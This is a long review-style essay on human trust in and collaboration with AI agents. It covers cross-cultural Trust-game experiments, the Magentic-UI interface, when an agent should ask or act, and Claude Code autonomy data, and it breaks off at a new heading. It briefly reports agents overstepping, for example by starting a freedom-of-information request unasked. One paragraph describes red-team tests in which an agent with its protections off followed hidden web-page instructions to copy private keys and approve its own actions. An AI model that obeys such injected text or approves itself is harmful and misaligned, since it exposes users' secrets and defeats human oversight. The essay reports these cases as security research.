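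OpenAI itself had defended detailed rules seven months earlier, in March. It argued that intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs a model should make between values, and that if a model's only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate. The revised Spec is far from that extreme because it keeps its firm limits and many specific defaults. But where it now relies on broad values, two careful readers, whether people or models, can more easily interpret its requirements differently.

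OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the new balance. If it repeats the August exercise to find out, the score will depend more than before on how the ranker interprets words such as "care". Using several rankers from different developers would help separate disagreement with the Spec from disagreement with one model's interpretation of it.

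## Japan and the United States: cooperating with an artificial partner

Rules written for an assistant, such as the Model Spec, cannot govern how people treat it. A driver may cut in front of a self-driving car because she knows it will brake, and a buyer may bluff an AI sales agent more freely than a human salesperson. Researchers often discuss such behaviour in terms of trust, which can mean at least three things here: what people say about an AI system, whether they cooperate with it when they could exploit it, and whether they rely on its advice. Confidence in a system can also lead people to exploit it, as it does with the driver.

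When people say they trust an AI, they may be mixing two kinds of trust. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, distinguish trust in a system's performance from moral trust, the belief that it is honest and means well. They cite a comparison of 20 systems in which performance mattered more for people's trust in Google Maps, and morality more for their trust in autonomous killer drones. Some philosophers object that people can only rely on a machine, not trust it, because trust requires goodwill from whoever is trusted. People don't seem to share this objection. In one study, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

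Calibrated trust means relying on an agent where it is reliable and not where it is unreliable, so more trust is not always better. Suppose the scheduling assistant almost never gets a time difference wrong but often misjudges which slot people would like. A user with calibrated trust accepts its time conversions unchecked but reviews its choice of slots. Calibration is a standard only for reliance, and doesn't settle how considerate people should be towards a machine.

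### The Trust game

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) uses two economic games to measure cooperation. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 points for themselves with none for the first player. If the second player shares with probability p, the first player earns 70p points on average by letting them decide, which is more than 30 when p is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

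In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each can earn more by being selfish, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if neither does. Karpus and colleagues compare it to two drivers who meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. Both get through quickly if both slow down, but each is tempted to push on and let the other brake.

The researchers recruited 600 people in Japan in the summer of 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from their earlier study. Everyone played one game once, for small sums of money, and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people in the same role had cooperated with each other. The table shows the percentage of players who cooperated.

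| Role | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 68 | 79 | 74 | 78 |
| Trust game, second player | 66 | 56 | 75 | 34 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41 | 42 | 49 | 36 |

The American first players were as willing to take a chance on an AI as on a person. Of the second players, 83 per cent expected the AI to cooperate, but once it had, only 34 per cent shared the points, compared with 75 per cent of those with a human partner. They expected the AI to behave well and took advantage of it, which Karpus and colleagues call algorithm exploitation.

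Players in Japan and the United States differed little in how they treated other people, and the second players in both countries shared about as often as people cooperate elsewhere. *Homo cooperans* (2026) reports a two-player experiment with 101,123 people in 125 countries, in which about two thirds cooperated. No experiment with artificial partners has been nearly as large.

Karpus and colleagues write that algorithm exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data cannot establish this. Japanese second players also shared less often with an AI than with a person, by ten percentage points. This gap was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed in the two games combined. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger. For American second players, the odds of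 sharing with an AI were 0.17 times the odds of sharing with a person, while for Japanese players they were 0.65 times, a ratio nearly four times as high. The difference between the countries was in the same direction in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but there it could have been due to chance.

People often cooperate less with machines than with other people, a pattern called the "machine penalty". Petrova (2026), in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, describes research in which people became less trusting, fair and cooperative when they knew an AI was deciding for their partner, but behaved normally when they weren't sure. The penalty may depend on the setting. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that in groups of people and AI agents, cooperation depends on how the members behave, not on which are human.

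### Guilt about exploiting a machine

After each game, players rated their feelings from 0 to 6. Japanese players who had exploited an AI reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Americans felt guiltier about exploiting a person (1.5), while the Japanese felt much the same about both kinds of partner. Expected guilt may explain the players' choices. The selfish split gives the second player 30 extra points, so someone who expects the guilt to outweigh those points will share. If Americans expect to feel little guilt towards a machine, they have less reason to share with it.

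The evidence for this is only correlational. Karpus and colleagues had no prior hypothesis about emotions, and they asked about guilt after the choice. The comparison also covers only players who exploited their partner. Those who would have felt worst presumably shared the points, so the average excludes them. Karpus and colleagues suggest other reasons. Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be more likely to imagine that a person benefits from the AI's score, although no one actually benefited.

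The translation may have contributed as well. In English, the researchers described the AI as "sensitive to outcomes of its decisions", much as people are. The Japanese version uses the verb *ki ni suru*, which usually means to care or worry about. Players who read that the AI cares how things turn out may well feel worse about leaving it with nothing. The researchers checked key passages by translating them back into English with Google Translate, which can easily miss a difference in tone.

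### Control over AI or connection with it

A theory from cultural psychology predicts that people will want different things from AI depending on their model of the self. In the independent model, a person is separate from their surroundings and acts on them to pursue their own goals. In the interdependent model, a person is connected to other people and things and adjusts to them. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) reasoned in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* that someone with an independent self will want AI to be a tool that works quietly in the background. Someone with an interdependent self should be more comfortable with an AI that has some influence of its own, because they already expect their surroundings to influence them.

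The researchers, most of them at Stanford, first tested the premise by showing people seven pictures of a person and an environment, joined by arrows of different sizes, and asking which relationship was ideal. On a scale where 7 means the person strongly influences the environment, European Americans averaged 4.5, African Americans 4.2 and Chinese participants 3.6. In the main study, 348 new participants each read about one imaginary future system, such as an AI that manages a home or helps a team work together, and described their ideal version of it.

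| | European American | African American | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 127 | 105 | 116 |
| Importance of control over the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection with the AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Want AI to have feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Want AI to need care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

The Chinese participants rated both connection and control as important, and Stanford HAI's *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (2024) notes that they still wanted some control. The groups differed much more over connection than over control. Group membership explained 17 per cent of the variation in answers about connection, compared with 5 per cent for control.

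The Chinese sample was younger, had more men, ranked higher on its country's income scale and was less familiar with AI. The differences remained after Ge and colleagues accounted for these factors. But the Chinese participants answered in another language, and the team had not yet established the reliability of its new questions. The two American groups are easier to compare because both answered in English and lived in the same country. African Americans still rated connection half a point higher than European Americans did, so translation can't be the whole explanation. The two groups rated control about equally.

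Other research complicates the contrast between East and West. Everett and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans and Indians trusted algorithms to a similar degree but for different reasons. Americans trusted an algorithm less if they worried it would overlook what was special about them, while familiarity with the algorithm mattered more for Indians. Karpus and colleagues cite a study in which people in China found it more acceptable to mistreat an automated vehicle in traffic than one with a human driver. People who want a connection with an ideal AI can evidently still be inconsiderate to an actual one.

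### Higher ratings, same donations

Stated trust also differs from behaviour when people ask for advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. Those with an adviser were told whether it was an AI or a human, although about a third of those with a human adviser didn't believe it.

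Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.35. They also found the chatbot more rational and convincing. Yet those who talked to it pledged an average of £25.80, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice. These differences were not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. By a rough calculation, the chatbot could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice.

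Such convincing advice may have changed so little because the chatbot usually affirmed what the participant was planning. In the transcripts, it did so in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for human advisers. When it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. But when the researchers put the decision to the model directly, without a conversation, it gave away the full £97 in all 20 trials, so in conversation it apparently adapted to the person it was advising. Participants could therefore follow its advice without changing their plans, and an unchanged average donation doesn't show that they ignored it.

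A cross-cultural experiment that Everett and colleagues cite found the opposite pattern in ratings. People said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones on moral questions, but changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. In both studies, a developer who looked only at the ratings would have wrongly expected behaviour to differ.

Researchers can also test calibration by using questions with a correct answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss puzzles about physics, probability and logic with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants in a fifth conversation.

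Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went along with the previously accurate chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the inaccurate one 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent, with no reliable difference between the two chatbots. People evidently couldn't tell from the conversation alone whether to trust a chatbot. A programmer gets this kind of feedback by running an agent's code, but a clinician may not learn for weeks whether a diagnosis was right.

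### The people behind the machine

People may also trust an AI because of whom they associate with it. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) examines whether people assign a race to AI systems that have no face, voice or name. Participants in the United States, Japan and India tended to associate such systems with Whiteness, according to *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds* (Dolan, 2026).

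In one of the American studies, 459 adults chose a racial group for each of six technologies, including AI, a chatbot and a self-driving car. They chose White 72 per cent of the time. A second group of 465 answered in their own words. They named a race for 75 per cent of the technologies, and 71 per cent of those answers were White, or about 53 per cent of all answers. The pattern held whatever the participant's own race. Both groups were answering a question about race, so the results don't show that people think about an AI's race when they use one.

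People who thought of AI as White also tended to trust its recommendations more. This alone doesn't show that perceived race causes trust, since those people may differ in other ways. A comparison of different descriptions of a system's training data gives stronger evidence that race affects how people value it. Participants gave less intellectually demanding work to a system described as having learned from Black and Latino adults than to one described as having learned from White adults or one whose description mentioned no group. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that research on humanoid robots is divided on whether such biases persist outside the lab.

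If the association is equally strong in Japan, many American players may see the AI as resembling the majority in their own country, while most Japanese players may see it as a foreigner. Karpus and colleagues didn't ask players whom they pictured, so this possibility remains untested.

### Culture, exposure or wording

Surveys show that stated trust in AI varies by country. Everett and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people, almost half of whom were willing to trust AI overall. People trusted AI in healthcare more than generative AI or AI for managing staff, and trust was higher in emerging economies such as Nigeria, India and Egypt. A review of more than 500 studies found that countries' average trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. Japan was among the less trusting countries, and the United States was in the middle.

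In the Trust game, the order was reversed, and Japanese players treated the AI better than Americans did. Both results can hold because a person can doubt that a machine works well and still feel bad about cheating it. A company that used national trust scores to predict where drivers would take advantage of its self-driving cars could therefore easily pick the wrong country.

The most popular explanation for Japanese consideration towards machines is cultural. Animism and Buddhism allow that objects may have souls, and Karpus and colleagues cite research showing that more people in Japan than in the United States believed robots can feel emotions. This fits the results on guilt, but their study did not measure these beliefs and found no systematic effect of how religious the players were.

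Another explanation is exposure to technology. Karpus and colleagues cite a review of 50 studies, which found that people in Japan and Korea encounter robots more often than people in Western countries but view them less favourably, possibly because they have a more realistic idea of what robots can do. Such experience could lower stated trust without making people less considerate, which would account for Japan's position in both kinds of study, but not for the guilt Japanese players felt.

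Wording affects surveys most. People in some countries avoid the ends of a scale, and a question about trust may mean something slightly different in each language. Choices in a game don't depend on a scale. Even when reporting emotions, Karpus and colleagues found, Japanese players gave extreme answers as readily as Americans when both partners had cooperated. The way researchers describe the partner can still affect how people play, as the Japanese text about the AI illustrates.

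An experiment could separate these explanations better than another survey. Researchers could randomly give bilingual players the instructions in English or Japanese, vary what they tell players about how much the AI cares, and record how often each player uses AI at work. They would also need new players in both countries, because Karpus and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, when few people had talked with an AI they might feel guilty about treating badly.

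## Magentic-UI: planning, asking and correcting through an interface

Someone who gives an agent a task at work can explain what they want, watch what the agent does and correct it, whereas players in the Trust game made one choice and could not explain it to their partner. Explaining, watching and correcting take time, and if they take longer than the task itself, the person might as well do without the agent. Designers of agent interfaces therefore try to find out how little the person and the agent can say to each other and still get the task right.

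### Common ground

People can be brief with each other because they have common ground, which *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) defines as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. Two pianists need it to play the same Mozart duet, start together and agree on how loud "forte" is. A colleague who has worked in the Hamburg office for a year can act on "the usual slot" without further explanation, but a scheduling assistant on its first day can't.

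People build common ground as they talk. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) describes how one person presents something and the other accepts it before they move on. In one example, a visitor says he is staying until Monday. The other speaker checks that he means a week from tomorrow, and he confirms it. Usually the listener just carries on, and both people take this as a sign that she has understood. This saves effort, but she may have misunderstood without noticing. An agent that carries on after a misunderstanding may pay for something before the user finds out.

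*Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) uses "common ground" in a narrow, practical sense. An agent and its user have common ground if they agree on the goal, the current state of the task and what is likely to happen next, whether or not the agent understands these things as a person would. The paper lists twelve communication problems that hinder this agreement.

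| Direction | What has to be communicated |
|---|---|
| Agent to user | What the agent can do; what it is about to do; what it is doing now; whether it has changed anything else; whether it achieved the goal |
| User to agent | What the agent should achieve; which preferences it should respect; what it should do differently next time |
| Both ways | How the user can check the agent; how the agent can behave consistently; how much detail to give; which past interactions matter |

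It can be hard for users to predict what an agent can do. Bansal and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a chart of a public dataset on leaves, and it plotted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but its coding tool had no internet access, so knowing that it could browse would not have helped the user predict this. In another of their examples, an agent that couldn't get data from a website began to file a freedom of information request.

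A user who asks an agent to plan a business trip may get scenic flights and a resort far from the meeting because the agent mistook the trip for a holiday.

Solving one problem can make another worse. An agent that deletes old files without asking may delete a project, but if it reports every small change, its user will start to ignore the reports. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, an agent moves a social media post to the day of a sensitive event, and the user misses the notice among dozens of others. They compiled their list of problems from earlier research and their experience building agents, so it doesn't show how often each problem occurs.

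### Booking a shuttle

Several of the same researchers at Microsoft then built an interface to work on these problems. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an employee who wants a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work. She types her request, and a language model called the orchestrator drafts a list of steps in plain English and assigns each one to a specialised agent, such as one that operates a web browser or one that writes code. She corrects the booking link and the pick-up point by editing the steps or sending a message, and the agents start work only after she accepts the plan.

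She can then watch the agent work in a browser window. If it picks a seat she doesn't like, she can take over the browser, choose another and hand control back. The agent can also hand control to her, because the orchestrator treats the user as a member of its team and can assign her a step, such as entering her card details. Its instructions are to try everything else before asking her for help.

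Before the agent confirms the booking, it needs her approval. The developers labelled each type of action by whether it can be undone. Scrolling is always harmless, so the agent scrolls without asking. Uploading a file always needs approval. A click may or may not need approval, so a separate language model judges each one. The user can also list the websites that the agent may visit without approval.

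When the task is finished, the employee can check the result by reviewing the agent's actions and screenshots or by asking follow-up questions. If she books the shuttle often, she can have a language model turn the session record, including her own messages, into a saved plan that she can edit and run again. Magentic-UI keeps no separate record of her preferences, so her preference for a window seat will carry over only if the plan includes it.

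Simple plans are easy to check, but they can't include alternatives such as "if the eight o'clock is full, take the next one". The agents also often do more within a step than its description covers, so a user who accepts a plan hasn't necessarily approved everything the agents then do.

### Simulated and real users

Mozannar and colleagues first tested the system with simulated users, on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, file handling and calculation. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The simulated user was either o4-mini, a stronger model, or GPT-4o with a person's notes on how to solve each question.

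| Condition | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 30.3% | – |
| With a stronger model as user | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| With a user who had notes | 51.9% | 10% |

The last result is a 71 per cent improvement with very few requests to the user. However, when the agent produced no answer, the simulated user gave one. The user with notes, which often contained the solution, did so on 18 per cent of the questions. Up to 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained could therefore come from the simulated user answering alone, rather than from the two working together. The test was too strict in one respect, though, since real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks.

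A user's help with hard questions matters less as models improve. By July 2025, the best system on GAIA's public leaderboard scored 80 per cent without a user. But a better model still has to learn which seat someone wants, and tests with real people are more informative about that.

Twelve people who were new to Magentic-UI each used it for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, listing tuna appetisers from a recipe site in a spreadsheet, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They rated its usability at 74.58 out of 100, though only five said they would like to use it frequently. Eight complained that it was slow.

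Seven participants edited plans to add their own preferences. Six thought the agent shouldn't need approval to put something in a shopping cart, while two preferred more approval requests than were strictly necessary. Five wanted the agent to ask more questions about what they wanted, such as their budget and whether they were vegan before it recommended a restaurant.

Participants were less careful when checking results. One participant noticed that the agent had taken aquarium prices from an unofficial website, and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." Another accepted five recipes although there were six. An approval request stops the agent until the user responds, but nothing makes them check the final answer. The study had no comparison group, and Mozannar and colleagues say measuring any gain in productivity would take long controlled trials.

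The team also tried 24 attacks, including fake browser updates and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None succeeded against the standard version. When the researchers switched off the protections, the agent followed hidden instructions to copy private security keys and to log into its own interface and approve its own actions. Requiring approval therefore protects the user only if the agent can't give that approval itself.

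### When to act and when to ask

Magentic-UI's rule for when to ask the user a question is a few sentences in a prompt. The developers settled on the wording by trying the system out, because they had no data on when a question would have been the right choice. Decision theory offers a more systematic approach. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) applied it to an assistant called LookOut, which read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability p that they wanted to schedule something. LookOut then used p to decide whether to wait, ask or open the calendar.

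Horvitz gives each combination of action and goal a utility u, a number for how good it is for the user:

value of acting = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, not wanted)

value of waiting = p × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(wait, not wanted)

Acting is better than waiting when p is above a threshold, which depends on how annoying unwanted help is compared with how useful wanted help is.

The choice between acting and asking works the same way, and it is easier to follow in minutes. Suppose the scheduling assistant has a 30 per cent chance of guessing wrong about which Thursday the project lead means. A wrong guess takes 20 minutes to put right, and a question takes 2 minutes of her time. Acting costs 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. The threshold is

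cost of a question / cost of a mistake = 2 / 20 = 10 per cent

If the chance of error is below 10 per cent, the assistant should act.

The formula also explains the complaints about the shopping cart. If removing an item takes ten seconds and answering an approval request takes five, asking saves time only when the agent is wrong more than half the time. If a mistake on a non-refundable booking is as bad as losing 200 minutes, and a question still takes 2 minutes, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error is above 1 per cent.

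The calculation assumes that the user's answer removes all doubt. If "Shall I go ahead?" would reduce the chance of error only from 30 to 25 per cent, asking it would save one minute on average but take two. "The 12th or the 19th?" takes no longer to answer and removes the doubt. The agent also needs an accurate estimate of its chance of error. If it estimates 5 per cent when the true figure is 30, it will always act without asking, and the user will lose 6 minutes on average instead of 2. A long running time may be a useful warning sign. On one set of web tasks, Magentic-UI's successful attempts took a median of 114 seconds and its failed ones 237.

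How much a question disrupts the user depends on what she is doing. In the middle of a meeting, she may lose 6 minutes of concentration, and then asking is no better than guessing. Horvitz recommends that agents consider waiting until an interruption is less distracting. Two Magentic-UI participants wanted the agent to ask several questions at once, so that it interrupted them only once. An agent can also do less but get it right. When LookOut couldn't work out the exact time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user.

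### Learning from corrections

The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained with their AssistanceZero method can only move, place a block, break one or wait. It can't ask questions, so it has to infer the goal of the assistance game from what the player builds. It gains a point for each correct action and loses a point for each wrong one. Ignoring later effects, it should therefore place a block whenever the block is more likely to be right than wrong.

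AssistanceZero separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position in the finished house and what the player will do next. A search program then uses these estimates to compare sequences of moves and chooses the most promising one. A standard method that had to learn both skills together hardly helped, because most of its early blocks were wrong and it learned to build almost nothing.

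With a simulated player, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26 per cent of the house and reduced the player's own actions from 245 to 179. Sixteen real players also needed significantly fewer actions with it than alone. The assistant could do some of the work before it knew much about the goal, such as digging out a foundation once the player had outlined it. It also used players' corrections to find its other mistakes.

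Acting first works in this game because mistakes are easy to fix. A wrong block takes one action to remove, and the assistant learns something about the plan from the removal. Mistakes are similarly easy to fix when an agent drafts text or rearranges a private to-do list, but an agent that books shuttles may already have paid by the time the user corrects it. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chat assistants in the same way, with messages as the actions, so that they could also ask questions.

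Learning from what people do also requires a realistic model of how they behave. The researchers based theirs on 18 recorded sessions with five people. Assistants trained with highly efficient simulated players did worst, since real people build more slowly and less directly. Because the model is based on only five people, it may fit some players' habits better than others'.

### Asking across cultures

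How much people mind being asked a question probably varies between workplaces and between cultures. A manager may see a question as a sign of care or of poor preparation. If being asked in front of a client is embarrassing, a 2-minute question may be as unwelcome as a 6-minute one, which would raise the threshold for asking from 10 to 30 per cent. Horvitz recommends courtesies that match what people expect of a benevolent assistant, and modelled LookOut's behaviour on a butler who withdraws when the user is busy. People with a different idea of good service might find such an assistant cold.

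An agent that assumes users agree if they carry on can miss an indirect refusal. "That may be a little difficult" can mean no, and in Persian taarof a first refusal can mean yes. Magentic-UI avoids some of this ambiguity by requiring the user to accept each plan explicitly. But people who dislike refusing outright may accept a plan they don't want, and clicking a button doesn't show their reluctance. Four of the twelve participants asked for a third option besides approving and rejecting an action, so that they could change plans more easily. This option might also suit people who would rather suggest a change than say no.

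Magentic-UI also assumes that the person at the keyboard has the authority to approve everything. In an office, that person might be allowed to move a meeting but not to pay a supplier, and some organisations expect a junior employee to consult a manager even about small changes. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) discusses a study of voice assistants shared by a household. One parent expected the assistant to step in if it learned that their teenager was drinking beer, which other families might not consider an emergency. The study also raised the question of what an assistant should do when a woman asks it where her daughter-in-law is.

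Almost none of this has supporting evidence. Mozannar and colleagues designed and tested Magentic-UI only in English, and neither they nor Laidlaw and colleagues compared users from different cultures. The figures for the embarrassed manager are only illustrative.

Users also differ in how often they want to be asked, as the twelve participants did. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that agents could learn each user's preference and request fewer approvals as trust grows. An agent could track how long its user takes to answer and how often the answer changes what it does, though a quick yes may also mean the user has stopped reading.

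### Team-mates and remote colleagues

*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) draws on what makes human teams work. It combines ideas from a workshop of 15 experts with 481 recommendations from 93 papers, and reduces them to 24 short rules. The rules cover every stage of a team's work, from setup to recording what it learned. Some are for the agent, such as telling its team-mates what it can and can't do. Others are for the person working with it, the team's designer, or the organisation, which should train its staff and audit its teams periodically.

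This division addresses a gap in Magentic-UI, where one user has to plan, supervise, approve and check. For example, the researchers first made users responsible for adapting the agent's behaviour to the task, but gave this job to the team's designer after experts said it would be too demanding for lay people. Before anyone starts work, an organisation could likewise decide who may approve a payment.

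Ten more experts tried the rules on descriptions of collaborations that had gone wrong, and the researchers discarded one set of answers. The experts found the rules relevant to coding and legal work but less so to a travel assistant, where one expert asked, "Who is the team here?" They also warned that explaining every step could make people rely on an agent too much. The study measured experts' opinions of the rules, and nobody has yet tested whether teams that follow the rules do better work.

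Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose a more specific model in *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, the agenda for a workshop at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They want researchers to design and study agents as remote colleagues. People who work in different cities can't glance at each other's desks or faces, so they have to say explicitly what they are doing and what they have understood. People who work with agents are in much the same position, and researchers have studied remote teams for decades.

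The main objection is that an agent isn't answerable for its work as a colleague is. A colleague who books the wrong shuttle may be embarrassed, will probably have to explain herself, and has a reputation to protect. Yao et al. acknowledge that agents lack this social accountability, as well as a body and experience of life. Agents also make unfamiliar mistakes, such as inventing a citation. A colleague's good work on one task is fair evidence of how she will do the next. Users can't assume this of the agent Bansal et al. describe, which checks a mathematical proof on one occasion and skips the check on another. The workshop experts whom Yurrita et al. consulted also called the relationship "intrinsically asymmetric" and asked for separate rules for people and agents.

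Making agents too much like human colleagues could also waste what agents do better. Cila notes that machines can have endless patience and don't take things personally. A user can reject an agent's plan five times without hurting anyone's feelings, which may matter most to people who find it hard to refuse a colleague. Yao and colleagues accept that the comparison with human colleagues is imperfect and use it mainly as a source of ideas. They also want agents to offer things that human teams find difficult, such as a lasting memory that records where each piece of information came from. The employee whose shuttle went to the wrong stop could then find out whether the mistake came from her own instructions, a saved plan or a web page.

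## Coding agents: who decides what, and who writes the rules

Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that software engineering accounts for nearly half of the actions agents take through the company's public programming interface. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code works in a project's folder, where it reads and changes code, runs commands, and stops when it has finished or needs an answer. Hundreds of thousands of people use Claude Code, compared with the twelve who tested Magentic-UI, so researchers can study how people share decisions with an agent in their ordinary work.

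### Planning and execution

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model read the transcripts and no researcher did. The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session, classified each as planning or execution, and judged whether the user or Claude had made it. Planning covers the goal, the general approach and the standard for calling the job finished, while execution covers details such as the choice of files, code and commands. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

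Suppose a developer who works on the scheduling assistant asks Claude Code to fix a bug that shifts the weekly call by an hour whenever Germany changes its clocks. She decides that the call should stay at the same Hamburg time, and that the job is done when a test covers both clock changes. Those are planning decisions. Claude Code makes the execution decisions about which function to rewrite and how to write the test.

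The averages count every decision equally, and execution decisions aren't always minor. Anthropic classes the choice of programming language as execution, for example, though a team may have to live with it for years. The 70 per cent figure also covers only sessions that a user steers. It leaves out automated sessions, which Anthropic says are a substantial share of activity.

The model also rated how expert each user seemed at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude more often than Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and notices when it mishandles the end of the month. A novice's prompt typically led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while an expert's led to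 12 actions and 3,200 words.

Much of this gap comes from other differences between the sessions. Once Anthropic accounted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9 per cent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 40 per cent more actions per prompt (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140 per cent more in the raw figures.

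Sessions with expert users also succeeded more often. Anthropic calls a success verified if the model judges that the user achieved their goal and the transcript contains hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices reached this standard in 15 per cent of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33 per cent. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Occupation mattered less. People in software jobs reached verified success in 30 per cent of sessions, and people in other jobs in 26 per cent.

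The ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcripts, so one may influence the other. If Claude misunderstands a clear request and the session goes badly, the user may look less expert than she is. Anthropic also sells the product it is studying, and it used its own model to label the sessions. When it compared some labels with automatic logs, more than 90 per cent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code did contain code changes. But logs can't show who made a decision, and Anthropic concedes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to show this conclusively. Outsiders can't read the transcripts, but Anthropic has published its full instructions to the model. Another team could use them with a different company's model on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and see whether the results are close to the 70 and 20 per cent.

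### Approving less and interrupting more

Claude Code asks for approval by default before it writes to a file or runs a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users can turn these requests off. In the February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

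The two trends are compatible. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent act without approval, interrupting is her only way to stop it.

A rough calculation suggests that this isn't the whole explanation. Let a be the percentage of turns people interrupt when they approve actions by hand, and b the percentage when they don't. If only the mix of the two ways of working changed with experience, then

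0.8a + 0.2b = 5 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 9

which gives a = 1 and b = 21. People would have to interrupt 21 times as often when the agent runs freely. This is possible but seems high, and Anthropic mentions another likely cause, which is that experienced users take on harder tasks.

Anthropic sees the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still supervising the agent. The reasons for interrupting partly support this. In 32 per cent of cases, users supplied missing technical context or a correction. But in 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent, users had enough help to continue on their own.

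Experienced users have calibrated trust if they rely on the agent only where it is reliable. Judging this requires knowing which actions were wrong and whether users stopped them, which the study did not measure and approval rates can't show. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a finding that users approve 93 per cent of permission requests. If 7 actions in 100 are bad, a careful user who refuses exactly those and a tired user who refuses 7 in 100 at random both approve 93 per cent, but the tired user stops, on average, only 7 per cent of the bad actions.

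Tiredness probably explains some of the shift. The programmer Simon Willison writes that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't make them behave safely. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may also come from users setting up the tool the way they wanted it all along, since everyone starts with manual approval. The experienced users are also an unusual group who may have trusted the agent more from the start. The study covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and was published on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day.

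An experiment could test whether experienced users review less because they trust the agent or because they are tired. With users' consent, a company could insert a few harmless but clearly wrong actions and compare how many of them new and experienced users stop. If experienced users caught as many as new ones while approving far fewer actions by hand, their trust would be well placed.

Anthropic has since added an "auto mode", in which a separate classifier checks each action for possible damage before it runs. Willison prefers this to constant requests but points out that it still fails to prevent the action in 11 per cent of cases. Claude Code also stops to ask for clarification. In the February study, it did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most commonly, it offered a choice between approaches. Anthropic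 warns that it may not be asking at the right moments.

### Reviewing twice as much code

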